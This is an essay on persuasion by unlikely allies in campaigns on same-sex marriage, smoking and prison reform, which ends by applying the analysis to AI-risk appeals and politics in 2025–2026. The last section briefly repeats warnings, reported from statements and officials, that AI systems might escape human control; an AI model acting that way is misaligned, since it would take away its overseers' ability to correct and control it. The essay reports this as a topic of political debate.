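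Sullivan and Olson made a similar argument twenty years apart, which allows a rough real-world comparison. In *Ted Olson, A Conservative For Civil Rights* (2010), Sullivan wrote that the argument had sounded "unavoidably self-serving" coming from a gay man, and he welcomed Olson's version. But some conservatives discounted Olson too. NewsBusters, a conservative media-monitoring site, described him in *Newsweek Column* (2010) as a "self-professed" lifelong Republican.

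### What the translation leaves out

People who accept a policy for their own reasons may not support going further than those reasons justify. The political scientist Marie Gottschalk made this objection to conservative prison reform in *Caught* (2015), arguing that campaigns focused on saving money and sparing minor offenders would leave most of the prison system in place. More than half of the people in American state prisons are there for violent offences, and many are serving long sentences.

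The campaign's own words partly support her objection. Right on Crime noted that one American adult in 33 was in prison, in jail, on probation or on parole, compared with one in 77 when Ronald Reagan was president. Returning to the Reagan-era ratio would mean cutting that share by more than half. Yet Right on Crime described the overuse of prison as long sentences for non-violent offenders who could live safely under supervision. In its statement of principles, it defended prison for "dangerous offenders and career criminals", so a legislator could sign the statement and still vote for longer sentences for violence.

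Some gay activists made a similar complaint about marriage. In 1989 Sullivan reported that many gay leaders regarded marriage as "co-optation into straight society". Kronzak answered Olson's essay with *Ted Olson, Keep Your Hands Off My Body* (2010), complaining that gay marriage had become a "family value" in the worst sense.

The disagreement had practical consequences. Sullivan opposed the domestic partnerships that some cities offered, partly because an elderly woman and her live-in nurse might qualify. Someone who wanted the law to support many kinds of household would count that as an advantage. Cameron's promise to recognise marriage in the tax system likewise offered nothing to people who lived together without marrying.

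Advocates may also strengthen values they would rather weaken. Feinberg and Willer warned that liberals who argue from loyalty or authority could make those principles more useful to conservatives in later disputes. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals whether they would use a reframed message, and found that opposition to doing so came from concerns about integrity.

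Moral arguments of any kind may make later bargaining harder. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* describes three experiments with messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral messages persuaded people but also led them to see the issue in more moral terms, which could make them less willing to compromise. Non-moral messages also persuaded people, but led them to see the issue in less moral terms. An argument about the cost of prisons may therefore leave legislators more room to negotiate than an argument about justice.

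### Whether partial wins lead to more

Reformers can reply that a limited victory makes the next one easier, because it builds trust and shows doubters that the change is safe. The marriage campaigns fit this account fairly well. Washington State's voters upheld domestic partnerships in 2009 and same-sex marriage in 2012. Minnesotans rejected the constitutional ban in November 2012, after advertisements that asked them only to vote against it, and their legislature legalised same-sex marriage six months later. But national opinion was moving the same way, and Democrats won both houses of Minnesota's legislature on the night the amendment failed.

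The translation also did not have to change people's view of homosexuality. Woodly's *The Importance of Public Meaning for Political Persuasion* cites a 2015 survey in which 51 per cent of Americans called same-sex relationships wrong at least some of the time, while 56 per cent supported same-sex marriage. At least 7 per cent therefore held both views. Their support helped make a majority, though it may be easier to lose than support from people who see nothing wrong with same-sex relationships.

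The reply is much weaker for people who wanted alternatives to marriage. Washington's 2012 marriage law took away an option that the earlier, partial victory had protected. In 2014 it turned most same-sex domestic partnerships into marriages, keeping the partnerships only for couples in which at least one person was 62 or older.

The record on prisons is mixed. In 2003 Congress voted to protect prisoners from rape, in 2008 to help them after release, and in 2018 to let some of them out sooner. Each law required more of conservatives than the one before, and the trust Pat Nolan had built through the first helped him with the second. But negotiators won votes for the 2018 law partly by making early release harder for some offenders, so Gottschalk's objection still applied. Louisiana is the clearest case against the reply, since it expanded parole in 2017 and abolished it for almost all new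 offenders in 2024.

Opponents of same-sex marriage had trouble naming anyone harmed by a wedding, as Charles Cooper found in court. Prison reform is easier to attack, because a single terrible crime by a released prisoner seems to refute the promise of savings and public safety that won conservatives over.

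## How much the messengers changed opinion and policy

Far fewer Americans smoke than in 1981, same-sex couples can marry in every state, and the country imprisons a smaller share of its people than in 2007. Accounts of these changes often give unlikely allies part of the credit. Any estimate of how much of a change a messenger caused depends on who or what one imagines in the messenger's place.

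Suppose, in an invented example, that support for a measure rises by 10 points during a campaign led by an unlikely ally. It would have risen by 7 points with no campaign, and by 9 if the usual advocates had run the same campaign with the same money. The campaign then caused 3 points of the rise, but only 1 of those came from using the unlikely ally instead of the usual advocates. Most published claims about Koop or Olson compare what happened with what would have happened without a campaign. Someone deciding whether to recruit an unlikely ally needs to know what would have happened with the same events and a more predictable messenger.

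The best evidence also differs for voters, politicians and laws. Researchers can randomly assign voters to hear different speakers, but they can't do that with party leaders, so claims about politicians rest on interviews, letters and the order in which people changed their positions. A vote count shows whether a law needed the ally's vote to pass, as with the four Republicans in New York, and comparing places with and without the law shows its effects.

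Real events are hard to interpret for two reasons, which Tappin and Hewitt (2021) describe in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*. Something else may have changed the views of both the politician and the public, or the politician may have changed position because the public already had. Either could be true of Portman's announcement in 2013.

### The long rise in support for same-sex marriage

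In the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, support for a right to same-sex marriage rose from 11.6 per cent of Americans in 1988 to 59.2 per cent in 2016. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, compared this with hundreds of other attitudes that American surveys had tracked for at least ten years and found that none had changed more or faster. Support for letting a poor woman have an abortion, for example, fell from 48.9 per cent in 1972 to 43.9 per cent in 2016.

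Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to a peak of 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Small movements in such polls mean little. In May 2004, after questions about gay rights, 42 per cent of people told Gallup that same-sex marriages should be valid. When Gallup left those questions out in March and July, only 33 and 32 per cent said so (Gallup 2024, trend tables). Earlier questions may therefore change a poll's result as much as a campaigner could hope to in a year.

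Public opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. A messenger who persuades adults can't take credit for that part of the change. The sociologist Dawn Baunach estimated that this generational replacement explained only about a third of the change in opinion on same-sex marriage from 1988 to 2010.

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, extended the analysis to 2018, using a question that had been asked for longer: whether sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all". They estimated the effect of replacement by multiplying how much more accepting people were for each later year of birth by the number of years the average birth year had advanced. They estimated how far people had changed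 their minds by multiplying the yearly change among people born at the same time by the length of the period.

| Period | Total rise in acceptance (points) | People changing their minds | Generational replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | about 17 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | about 27 | 21.0 | 8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | about 47 | 27.2 | 17.4 |

The two parts do not add up exactly to the total because the method fits straight lines to uneven trends. The method also can't fully separate the effects of ageing from those of changing times. Still, it is fairly clear that acceptance would have risen by about 8 points instead of 27 if nobody had changed their mind after 2002.

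Many people changed their minds, but this began long before Olson, Portman and the converts in the television advertisements spoke out. Between 1991 and 2002, people changed their minds at a rate of about 0.9 points a year, and the rate then rose to about 1.3. The earlier rate would have produced 14 of the 21 points of change in the sixteen years after 2002. That leaves about 7 points for everything new in that period, including legal weddings in Massachusetts, Obama's announcement, the lawsuits, the advertisements and the Republican converts. As with smoking in the 1980s, though, the earlier rate might have slowed without these new influences.

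Rosenfeld dates the turn to 1992 and proposes two causes. Bill Clinton promised gay rights in his presidential campaign that year, when almost no national leader had done so, and during the 1990s many more Americans learned that a friend or relative was gay. Personal contact fits the long trend better than Clinton's influence does, because acceptance kept rising after he signed the Defense of Marriage Act. People who know gay people well are more likely to support same-sex marriage, even after researchers allow for religion and ideology, but Lee and Mutz (2018) point out that gay people may come out mainly to those they expect to be sympathetic.

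Laws may also change opinion. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite research finding that residents of states that legalised same-sex marriage became more accepting afterwards. If the laws caused this change, a legislator who cast a needed vote may have changed more minds by helping to pass the law than by anything he said.

### The Republican reversal

Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 per cent in 2021 and 2022 to 37 per cent by May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Support among independents fell by six points to 67 per cent, while support among Democrats stayed at 87 per cent. Republican support is back at its 2015 level, having lost two-thirds of the gain made since 2010, when it was 28 per cent.

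Some of the fall could come from changes in who identifies as Republican, since Gallup interviews different people each year. Those changes can't explain all of it, because support among all adults also fell, from 71 to 65 per cent. *LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States*, by the pollster PRRI, suggests a milder decline, with Republican support at 50 per cent in 2024.

Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders attacked diversity programmes. Those attacks are a plausible cause, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. If Republicans accepted same-sex marriage partly because respected Republicans did, other Republicans could talk them out of it. People who changed their minds because of a gay daughter or neighbour would presumably be harder to dissuade.

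Legal protection for same-sex marriage has held up better than Republican support for it, which has fallen in Gallup's polling. Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court turned away a challenge to its same-sex marriage ruling in 2025. The Respect for Marriage Act also remains in force.

### What Proposition 99 did to smoking

In 1988, Patrick Reynolds endorsed Proposition 99, a California tobacco tax. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller) estimates that by 2000 the law had cut annual cigarette sales by about 26 packs per person. This is the strongest estimate of a law's effect in any of these campaigns.

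Because Californians already bought far fewer cigarettes than people in the rest of the country, the researchers compared the state with a "synthetic California", a weighted average of other states that resembled California before the vote. They left out states that had started large tobacco programmes or raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more. For the remaining 38, they used a computer to find the weights that best matched California's past sales, cigarette prices, share of young people and beer consumption. The result was 33 per cent Utah, 23 per cent Nevada, 20 per cent Montana, 16 per cent Colorado and 7 per cent Connecticut.

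In 1988, cigarette sales were 90.1 packs per person in California and 91.6 in synthetic California, compared with an average of 114.2 across all 38 states. The California and synthetic California figures diverged after the vote, and the gap widened through the 1990s. It averaged almost 20 packs per person a year, or about a quarter of sales.

To check for a fluke, Abadie and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the other 38 states as if it had passed the measure. They compared how well each synthetic state matched the real one before and after 1988. No other state showed as sharp a break as California, and the chance that a state picked at random would show the sharpest break is 1 in 39, or 2.6 per cent. An earlier study by Fichtenberg and Glantz used ordinary regression and found a smaller effect by 1997, 14 packs compared with Abadie and colleagues' 24. This was probably partly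 because Fichtenberg and Glantz compared California with the whole country, including states that had copied it.

The 26 packs are the combined effect of several measures. Proposition 99 raised the tax and funded advertising, school programmes and research, initially at more than $100 million a year. It also encouraged towns to restrict smoking, and by 2000 about 140 local laws for smoke-free restaurants had followed. Because all of this happened in the same state at roughly the same time, a comparison between states can't show how much each measure contributed.

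Fichtenberg and Glantz found that the measure sped up the decline by 2.72 packs a year until 1992, when the governor halted the advertising, and by only 0.67 packs a year after the campaign returned with less money. That suggests the advertising mattered. However, a tax rise has much of its effect in the first few years, so the slowdown could have come partly from the tax.

Californians were also buying fewer cigarettes before the vote. Their purchases fell from 120 packs each in 1980 to 90 in 1988, nearly four packs a year. Purchases in the synthetic California fell at the same pace, so the comparison accounts for this decline if, without the law, purchases in the real California would have kept following those in Utah and Nevada. But Californians voted for a tobacco tax and people in those states did not. If Californians were turning against smoking faster, some of the later gap would have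 opened without the law.

None of this evidence measures the effect of a messenger. Koop's reports reached Nevada as well as California, so the comparison cancels out any effect he had nationally. The AIDS mailing went to every household, which left none without a brochure for comparison. Reynolds could have affected sales only by helping the measure to pass. If he raised its chances by one percentage point, a figure invented here for illustration, his expected effect would be 1 per cent of 26 packs for each of about 34 million Californians, or nearly 9 million packs in 2000 alone. A small influence on whether a major law passes can therefore have a large expected effect, but the polls give no reason to assume that he raised the measure's chances by one point rather than zero.

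### Prisons with and without conservative reformers

Texas is the best-known case of conservative reform, but its prison population fell by only about 6 per cent between 2006 and 2018. Over the same years, prison populations fell by a quarter or more in New York, New Jersey and California, where conservatives did not lead the reforms.

That comparison is unfair to Texas, because its population grew by about a fifth. Imprisonment per resident fell by between a fifth and a quarter in Texas, somewhat more than a quarter in New York and about a third in California. The national rate fell by about 14 per cent. Texas therefore reduced its rate by more than the country as a whole but by somewhat less than these three states, though it began with a much higher rate than any of them.

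The fall had different causes in the other states. In New York it began around 1999, when the police in New York City started making fewer felony drug arrests. In California the main cause was an order from federal judges to reduce prison numbers, because overcrowding had made medical care unconstitutionally poor. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2011. The state then sent many lower-level offenders to county jails, so the total number of people behind bars fell by less than the number in state prisons. Even California had some conservative help, since Newt Gingrich endorsed a 2014 ballot measure that reduced several felonies to misdemeanours.

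The long fall in crime gave courts in every state fewer people to sentence, and the 2008 recession strained every state's budget. Both would have reduced imprisonment somewhat even without a campaign.

Researchers could try to build a synthetic Texas, as Abadie and colleagues did for California. But most states passed some kind of sentencing reform in the same decade, often after their lawmakers heard about Texas, so few are left for comparison. The trends show that a state could cut imprisonment substantially without conservative leadership, but not that Texas could have done so with Republicans in control of its legislature and governor's office.

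### Messages from the audience's own group

Experiments come closest to comparing an unlikely messenger with a predictable one. Between 2011 and 2014 the political scientists Brian Harrison and Melissa Michelson ran a series in which they varied the apparent source of a message supporting same-sex marriage. The table uses results they summarised for Good Authority, a political science website.

| Audience | Messenger from the group | Compared with | Extra support |
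|---|---|---|---|
| Religious people | A reverend | An ordinary citizen | 11 points |
| Fans of the Green Bay Packers football team | LeRoy Butler, a former Packers player | The rapper Jay-Z | 14 points |
| Football fans around the 2013 Super Bowl | Brendan Ayanbadejo, who played for one of the finalists | An anonymous source | More than 10 points |
| Black residents of the Atlanta area | Black callers who mentioned Obama's support | Callers who were not black | About 13 points |

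These are large effects for a message of a sentence or two. In *More Than a Game*, Harrison and Michelson (2016) attribute them to people's wish to fit in. A fan who learns that other fans support same-sex marriage agrees to feel more like one of them. The null result in Wisconsin supports this explanation. People who did not follow the Packers responded no differently to Butler than to Jay-Z, so Butler was not simply a better advocate.

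Of the messengers in the table, the reverend is closest to an unlikely ally, because many people associate the clergy with opposition to same-sex marriage. A linebacker is a surprising messenger but does not come from an opposing camp. The Atlanta comparison is the weakest, because the callers' race and the mention of Obama changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Black respondents may also have answered a black caller more frankly, or more politely.

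Harrison and Michelson wrote on OUPblog that the approach worked "most of the time", so some trials failed. They also recorded opinions only once, in the same call or conversation as the appeal, so nobody knows whether the 11-point difference lasted even a week. A religious listener may say yes to a stranger who has just quoted a minister and then forget about it.

In larger studies of real conversations, however, people were not reliably more likely to change their minds when the person they talked to shared their race, sex or age. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, by Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, combined eight experiments with 6,139 observations, on transgender rights, immigration, abortion and hostility between the parties. In a small survey beforehand, 80 per cent of academics and campaigners had expected a match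 on race to help.

Whether canvassers shared a race with the people they spoke to made almost no difference. The conversations moved opinion by about 0.10 standard deviations on average. Sharing a race added 0.007, and the margin of error rules out an added effect much above 0.06.

The two sets of results may not conflict. Someone who reads one sentence from a footballer has little to go on except who said it, while someone who talks with a canvasser for ten minutes has plenty to think about. Being a Packers fan or a Baptist is also a matter of allegiance, unlike being 50 years old. Broockman and colleagues did not test whether a canvasser of the same faith or party persuades better, which is what a campaign would most want to know about an unlikely ally.

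### How much party cues move people

Recent experiments suggest that party leaders' cues do move their followers, but by less and for a shorter time than the early literature implied.

Tappin and Hewitt told American adults where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood on five issues. Participants' opinions moved about half a point on a seven-point scale towards the position of their own party's leader. Among the 773 people who completed both surveys, roughly half of the effect remained three days later. The researchers chose issues on which cues from party leaders were known to shift opinion, such as whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve, so the initial effect was probably larger than usual.

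Party cues in ordinary news are less blunt than those in experiments. In *The effect of real-news party cues* (Skytte 2025), 12,177 Americans read versions of 70 real news articles with or without references to the parties' positions. The references had mostly modest effects on readers' opinions of the policies.

Partisans don't seem to ignore every argument that their own leader rejects, which weakens one reason for thinking that an unlikely ally is essential. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* describes a survey of more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters on 24 issues. Some learned their leader's position, some read arguments against it, some saw both and some neither. The arguments moved people by about the same amount whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction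 of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and got the same result.

A predictable messenger with a good argument can therefore make some progress with the other side. But the arguments in that study had no named advocate, and respondents had agreed to read them, whereas a Republican voter in 2013 could turn off the television when a gay-rights group appeared.

Experiments can also underestimate the effect of cues. If most people already know where their party stands, telling them again changes nothing, even though the party may have formed their opinion years before. This problem matters most for familiar issues such as same-sex marriage and least for proposals that few people have heard of.

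### Countries that changed without them

Same-sex marriage did not depend on prominent converts from the other side in the Netherlands, Spain or Canada. The Netherlands legalised it first, in 2001, when the Christian Democrats were in opposition. Spain and Canada followed in 2005, ten years before the United States. Spain's Socialist government passed the law although the main conservative party and the Catholic Church opposed it. In Canada, courts in most provinces had already ruled for same-sex couples, and most Conservative members of parliament voted against the bill.

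All three have parliaments in which a governing majority can usually pass its bills. In the American campaigns, opponents could block bills through the Republican majority in New York's Senate and the 60-vote rule in the US Senate. Unlikely allies mattered more there because campaigners needed some of their opponents' votes.

Ireland had to hold a referendum to legalise same-sex marriage, and its campaigners used surprising messengers. Days before the vote in May 2015, Brighid and Paddy Whyte, an elderly Catholic couple, appeared in a widely shared video asking people to vote yes. But the leaders of all the main parties also supported the change, and 62 per cent of voters approved it, so the Whytes are unlikely to have decided the result.

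Between 1980 and 1990, the share of adults who smoked cigarettes fell by about 23 per cent in both the United States and Britain, although Britain had no equivalent of Koop. The American share fell from 33.2 to 25.5 per cent, and the British share from about 39 to 30 per cent. Britain had its own doctors' campaigns and cigarette taxes, so the comparison does not prove that Koop had no effect, but it makes it harder to believe that the American decline depended on him.

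### Rating the evidence

In the table, "strong" means a vote count or a repeated experiment rules out most other explanations. "Moderate" means good experiments exist but cover short periods or artificial settings, and "weak" means the evidence is mainly timing or what participants said.

| What the ally may do | Best evidence | Main gap | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast a needed vote | Vote counts in New York in 2011 and the U.S. Senate in 2022 | Why each legislator switched | Strong |
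| Shift stated opinion at once, as a member of the audience's group | Experiments with a reverend and football players | No follow-up; no benefit from shared race, sex or age in longer conversations | Moderate |
| Give a party cue | Large experiments, including one with real news articles | Modest effects, half gone in three days in one study | Strong that it happens, weak that it lasts |
| Persuade by describing a change of mind | An experiment with one speaker, on genetically modified crops | No test with other converts or in a real campaign | Weak to moderate |
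| Vouch for a cause to politicians | Reformers' and legislators' own accounts | No count of votes that changed because of it | Weak |
| Attract press | Studies showing that news favours disputes within a party | No measure of coverage with and without the ally | Weak to moderate |
| Reveal inside information | Testimony from former cigarette models and a lobbyist | No test that keeps the words and changes the speaker | Weak |
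| Cause a long national change in opinion or behaviour | Trends in marriage polls, smoking and imprisonment | The trends began earlier or also occurred elsewhere | Weak |

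## Who the unexpected voices on AI risk are

Most Republican voters already want rules for AI, so they are not opponents as they were on same-sex marriage. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, nationally and in six states, five of them Republican. Of those surveyed, 71 per cent thought AI "a big threat" or "concerning", and Trump voters and Harris voters both strongly supported regulating AI companies. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI. In that poll, 79 per cent wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security.

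Both pollsters have an interest in these answers. Toscano and Stone wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. But Kahn reports that repeated polls have found most Republicans worried about AI. Much of this worry is about jobs, schools and children's mental health rather than AI catastrophe.

Party mattered more among officials a few years earlier. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican local policymakers supported government regulation of AI significantly less than Democrats did. Republicans may have changed their minds since then, or Republican officials may differ from Republican voters.

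The camp that opposes mandatory rules is therefore fairly small. It consists of Donald Trump, most of his advisers, and a group of technology investors and company heads. One of its most influential members is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House "AI czar" until March 2026. He is an accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed faster, and he believes federal regulation would help China overtake the United States.

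### Whom Steve Bannon surprises

Journalists most often single out Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, from lists of people worried about AI. Liberals may find him surprising, but he has been warning listeners to his *War Room* podcast about AI and jobs for more than a year. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* he called AI "the central issue of our time" and asked whether "the tech bros" or the American people would run the country. His distrust of technology companies leads him to his position on AI, much as libertarians' distrust of the state leads them to support shorter prison sentences.

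Even if Bannon's support is unsurprising, he can still vouch for the cause among conservatives because he is loyal to their side. His signature is weaker evidence that the risk is real, because he already regards technology executives as an unelected elite and would probably favour restraining them anyway.

A statement from Sacks would be much more informative. So would one from Marc Andreessen, an investor who has called developing AI "a moral obligation", or from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who in 2025 dismissed the idea of existential risk. None of the three is among the prominent signatories of the appeals described below.

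Elon Musk was once an unlikely ally from among AI developers. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, which asked AI labs to pause their most advanced work for at least six months but did not commit him to anything. He then founded an AI company, and in May 2026 he called Trump to argue against a purely voluntary testing scheme.

### Five appeals and what followed

| Date | Appeal | Main request | What followed |
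|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Geoffrey Miller's speech at the National Conservatism Conference | Shut down all development of superintelligence | No known policy response |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Ban its development until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | The White House kept pressing for light regulation |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | 34 principles, including criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm | No known policy response |
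| May 2026 | Letter from more than 60 Trump allies | Mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous models | A voluntary testing order |
| November 2026 | Statement on the AI company Anthropic | Reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power" | The company's share sale went ahead |

Miller, a conservative psychologist at the University of New Mexico, had been speaking about the dangers of AI for a decade. He published his speech in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including staff from the Trump administration. He began with human extinction, but said many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" about it, so he spent most of the speech arguing that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He called it a false god and compared it to mass immigration. This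 was moral reframing by a member of the audience's own camp. He reported good questions and a lot of interest from conservative media, but nobody measured whether he changed any minds.

The October statement had a wider range of signatories. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, five Nobel laureates, and two former national security officials, Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. It highlights Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest supporters. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement and also funds Transformer's publisher. Within about three months, Trump had ordered Sacks and the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI.

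In March, Bannon and Beck endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). They also wanted labels on AI-generated content and a ban on treating AI systems as legal persons. The Future of Life Institute helped coordinate the declaration and spent $8 million on advertisements in five states.

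The May letter had a narrower group of signatories and made a narrower request. Humans First, a conservative group, organised it, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the letter's call for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous systems. The signatories compared AI with nuclear material and aircraft, which the government already inspects.

Days later the government came close to adopting a much weaker version. Officials had drafted an order that would let companies voluntarily submit models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, and executives were already travelling to the signing ceremony on 21 May when Trump called it off. Kahn reports that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had lobbied Trump against the order. Sacks had reportedly told officials that he would not oppose it, but then warned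 Trump that a later president could make the testing compulsory.

Trump signed a similar voluntary order on 2 June (O'Brien, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing (NPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026), so the letter's main demand failed. The letter probably deserves little credit for the voluntary scheme, because officials had been negotiating it for weeks before the letter appeared. They were reacting to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that the company had limited its release.

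The same few people and organisations were behind several of these appeals. Bannon signed three of the four documents. The Future of Life Institute organised or helped to coordinate two, and one of its officers, Jason Van Beek, signed the other two. Miller signed the letter and the November statement. The five appeals in fourteen months therefore came from overlapping groups, not from five separate ones that reached the same conclusion.

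### What the accelerationists signed

The November statement is the only one of the five that accelerationists signed. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name "Beff Jezos", and the programmer George Hotz. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed too.

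Verdon could sign *The MisAnthropic Statement* without accepting that AI might escape human control, so his signature alone does not make him a remarkable convert. The statement reports that Anthropic warns of this danger, accuses the company of racing to create it anyway, and says that the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors and employees. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary could still agree that Anthropic is being hypocritical. An accelerationist might also object mainly to one company gaining so much power, or to its lobbying for regulation.

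Some signatories also had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's xAI, now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models. Their signatures are less surprising given these interests, though the charges may still be true.

The signatories did not ask for a law in their statement. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by then, but it was published only one day before the sale and had little chance of stopping it. The record amount is therefore better evidence of investors' appetite for AI than of the signatories' influence.

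### Officials, defectors and pastors

Former officials, and a few serving ones, have lent the cause some authority. In September 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a survey in which dozens of them put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half the respondents had worked for the Defense Department. But no senior official has used a government office to campaign on AI risk the way C. Everett Koop used his. Also in September 2026, a top Pentagon official publicly rejected an Anthropic researcher's warning, according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (Claims Journal, 2026).

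Some of AI's defectors helped to build the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 and began warning about it. The November signatories include Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher. Such people understand the product they are warning about, whereas David Goerlitz was only a model in cigarette advertisements. Former researchers may also know what happened inside a laboratory, though Hinton bases his general warnings mainly on his scientific judgement, not on company secrets.

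They attract the same attacks Goerlitz did. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became widely known. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Johnston describes long social media threads "exposing" former employees who warn about AI and accusing them of serving left-wing or globalist agendas. He argues that industry insiders are promoting the attacks. Johnston runs a group that campaigns to hold AI companies to account, and he signed the November statement. From the other direction, Torres, who rejects much of the AI safety movement's philosophy, called the publicity around Coxon an apparently "coordinated effort" in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026). Publicity for whistleblowers usually involves some coordination, which has no bearing on whether their warnings are correct.

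People who worry about AI also disagree about whether employees should defect. One proposal is that anyone who thinks their company is recklessly building something world-ending should resign and tell governments and the press why. The essayist Scott Alexander opposes this because he wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies stay ahead of the others and use their lead to make the technology safer. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is functionally the same as the openly nationalistic case for racing ahead. He thinks Silicon Valley's AI thinkers have given up on large coalitions in favour of small ones. If most employees follow Alexander's advice, defectors will remain few.

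Religious leaders are well represented. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, signed in October, and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed the March declaration. About three dozen of the May letter's 61 signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The pastors do not yet seem to have anything like Prison Fellowship's volunteers, whose letters reached every congressional office.

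### Access to Trump and votes in Congress

Many conservatives now support AI regulation, but few have the access to Trump that reformers used to win his support for the First Step Act. Those reformers had Jared Kushner inside the White House and governors who could tell Trump about their own experience. On AI, Trump took calls from opponents of regulation on the decisive morning.

In May, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, came closest to being an ally inside the administration. He suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

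Trump's public position hardened afterwards. In September, after two Anthropic researchers had warned of human extinction, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). He also resisted industry leaders' own requests for more oversight, Scripps News reported in *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). Later that month he told the United Nations that American documents would start calling AI "super intelligence" and that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

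Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. That makes hearings and votes on AI bills easier to arrange, but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Republicans therefore still hold the deciding votes. Trump gave no sign of changing his mind after the defeat, and was soon praising the "riches" that AI would bring, as Porter reported in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (2026).

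Sceptics of the AI industry have done better at blocking bills, which takes fewer votes than passing them. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to attach a ban on state AI laws to bills that Congress had to pass, and failed both times, according to Toscano and Stone. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican who says AI works "against the working man", is an obvious candidate to vote for regulation. But he already criticises the industry, and a two-thirds majority would also need Republicans who have so far followed Trump.

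### Testing who should deliver the warning

Experiments that vary who delivers an AI warning are hard to find, and none of those described here tested an unlikely ally warning of AI catastrophe. The closest in design comes from Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist, or to read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, bad news lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. The content mattered far more than the messenger. However, readers would expect either messenger to report such news, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would respond to a warning from an accelerationist.

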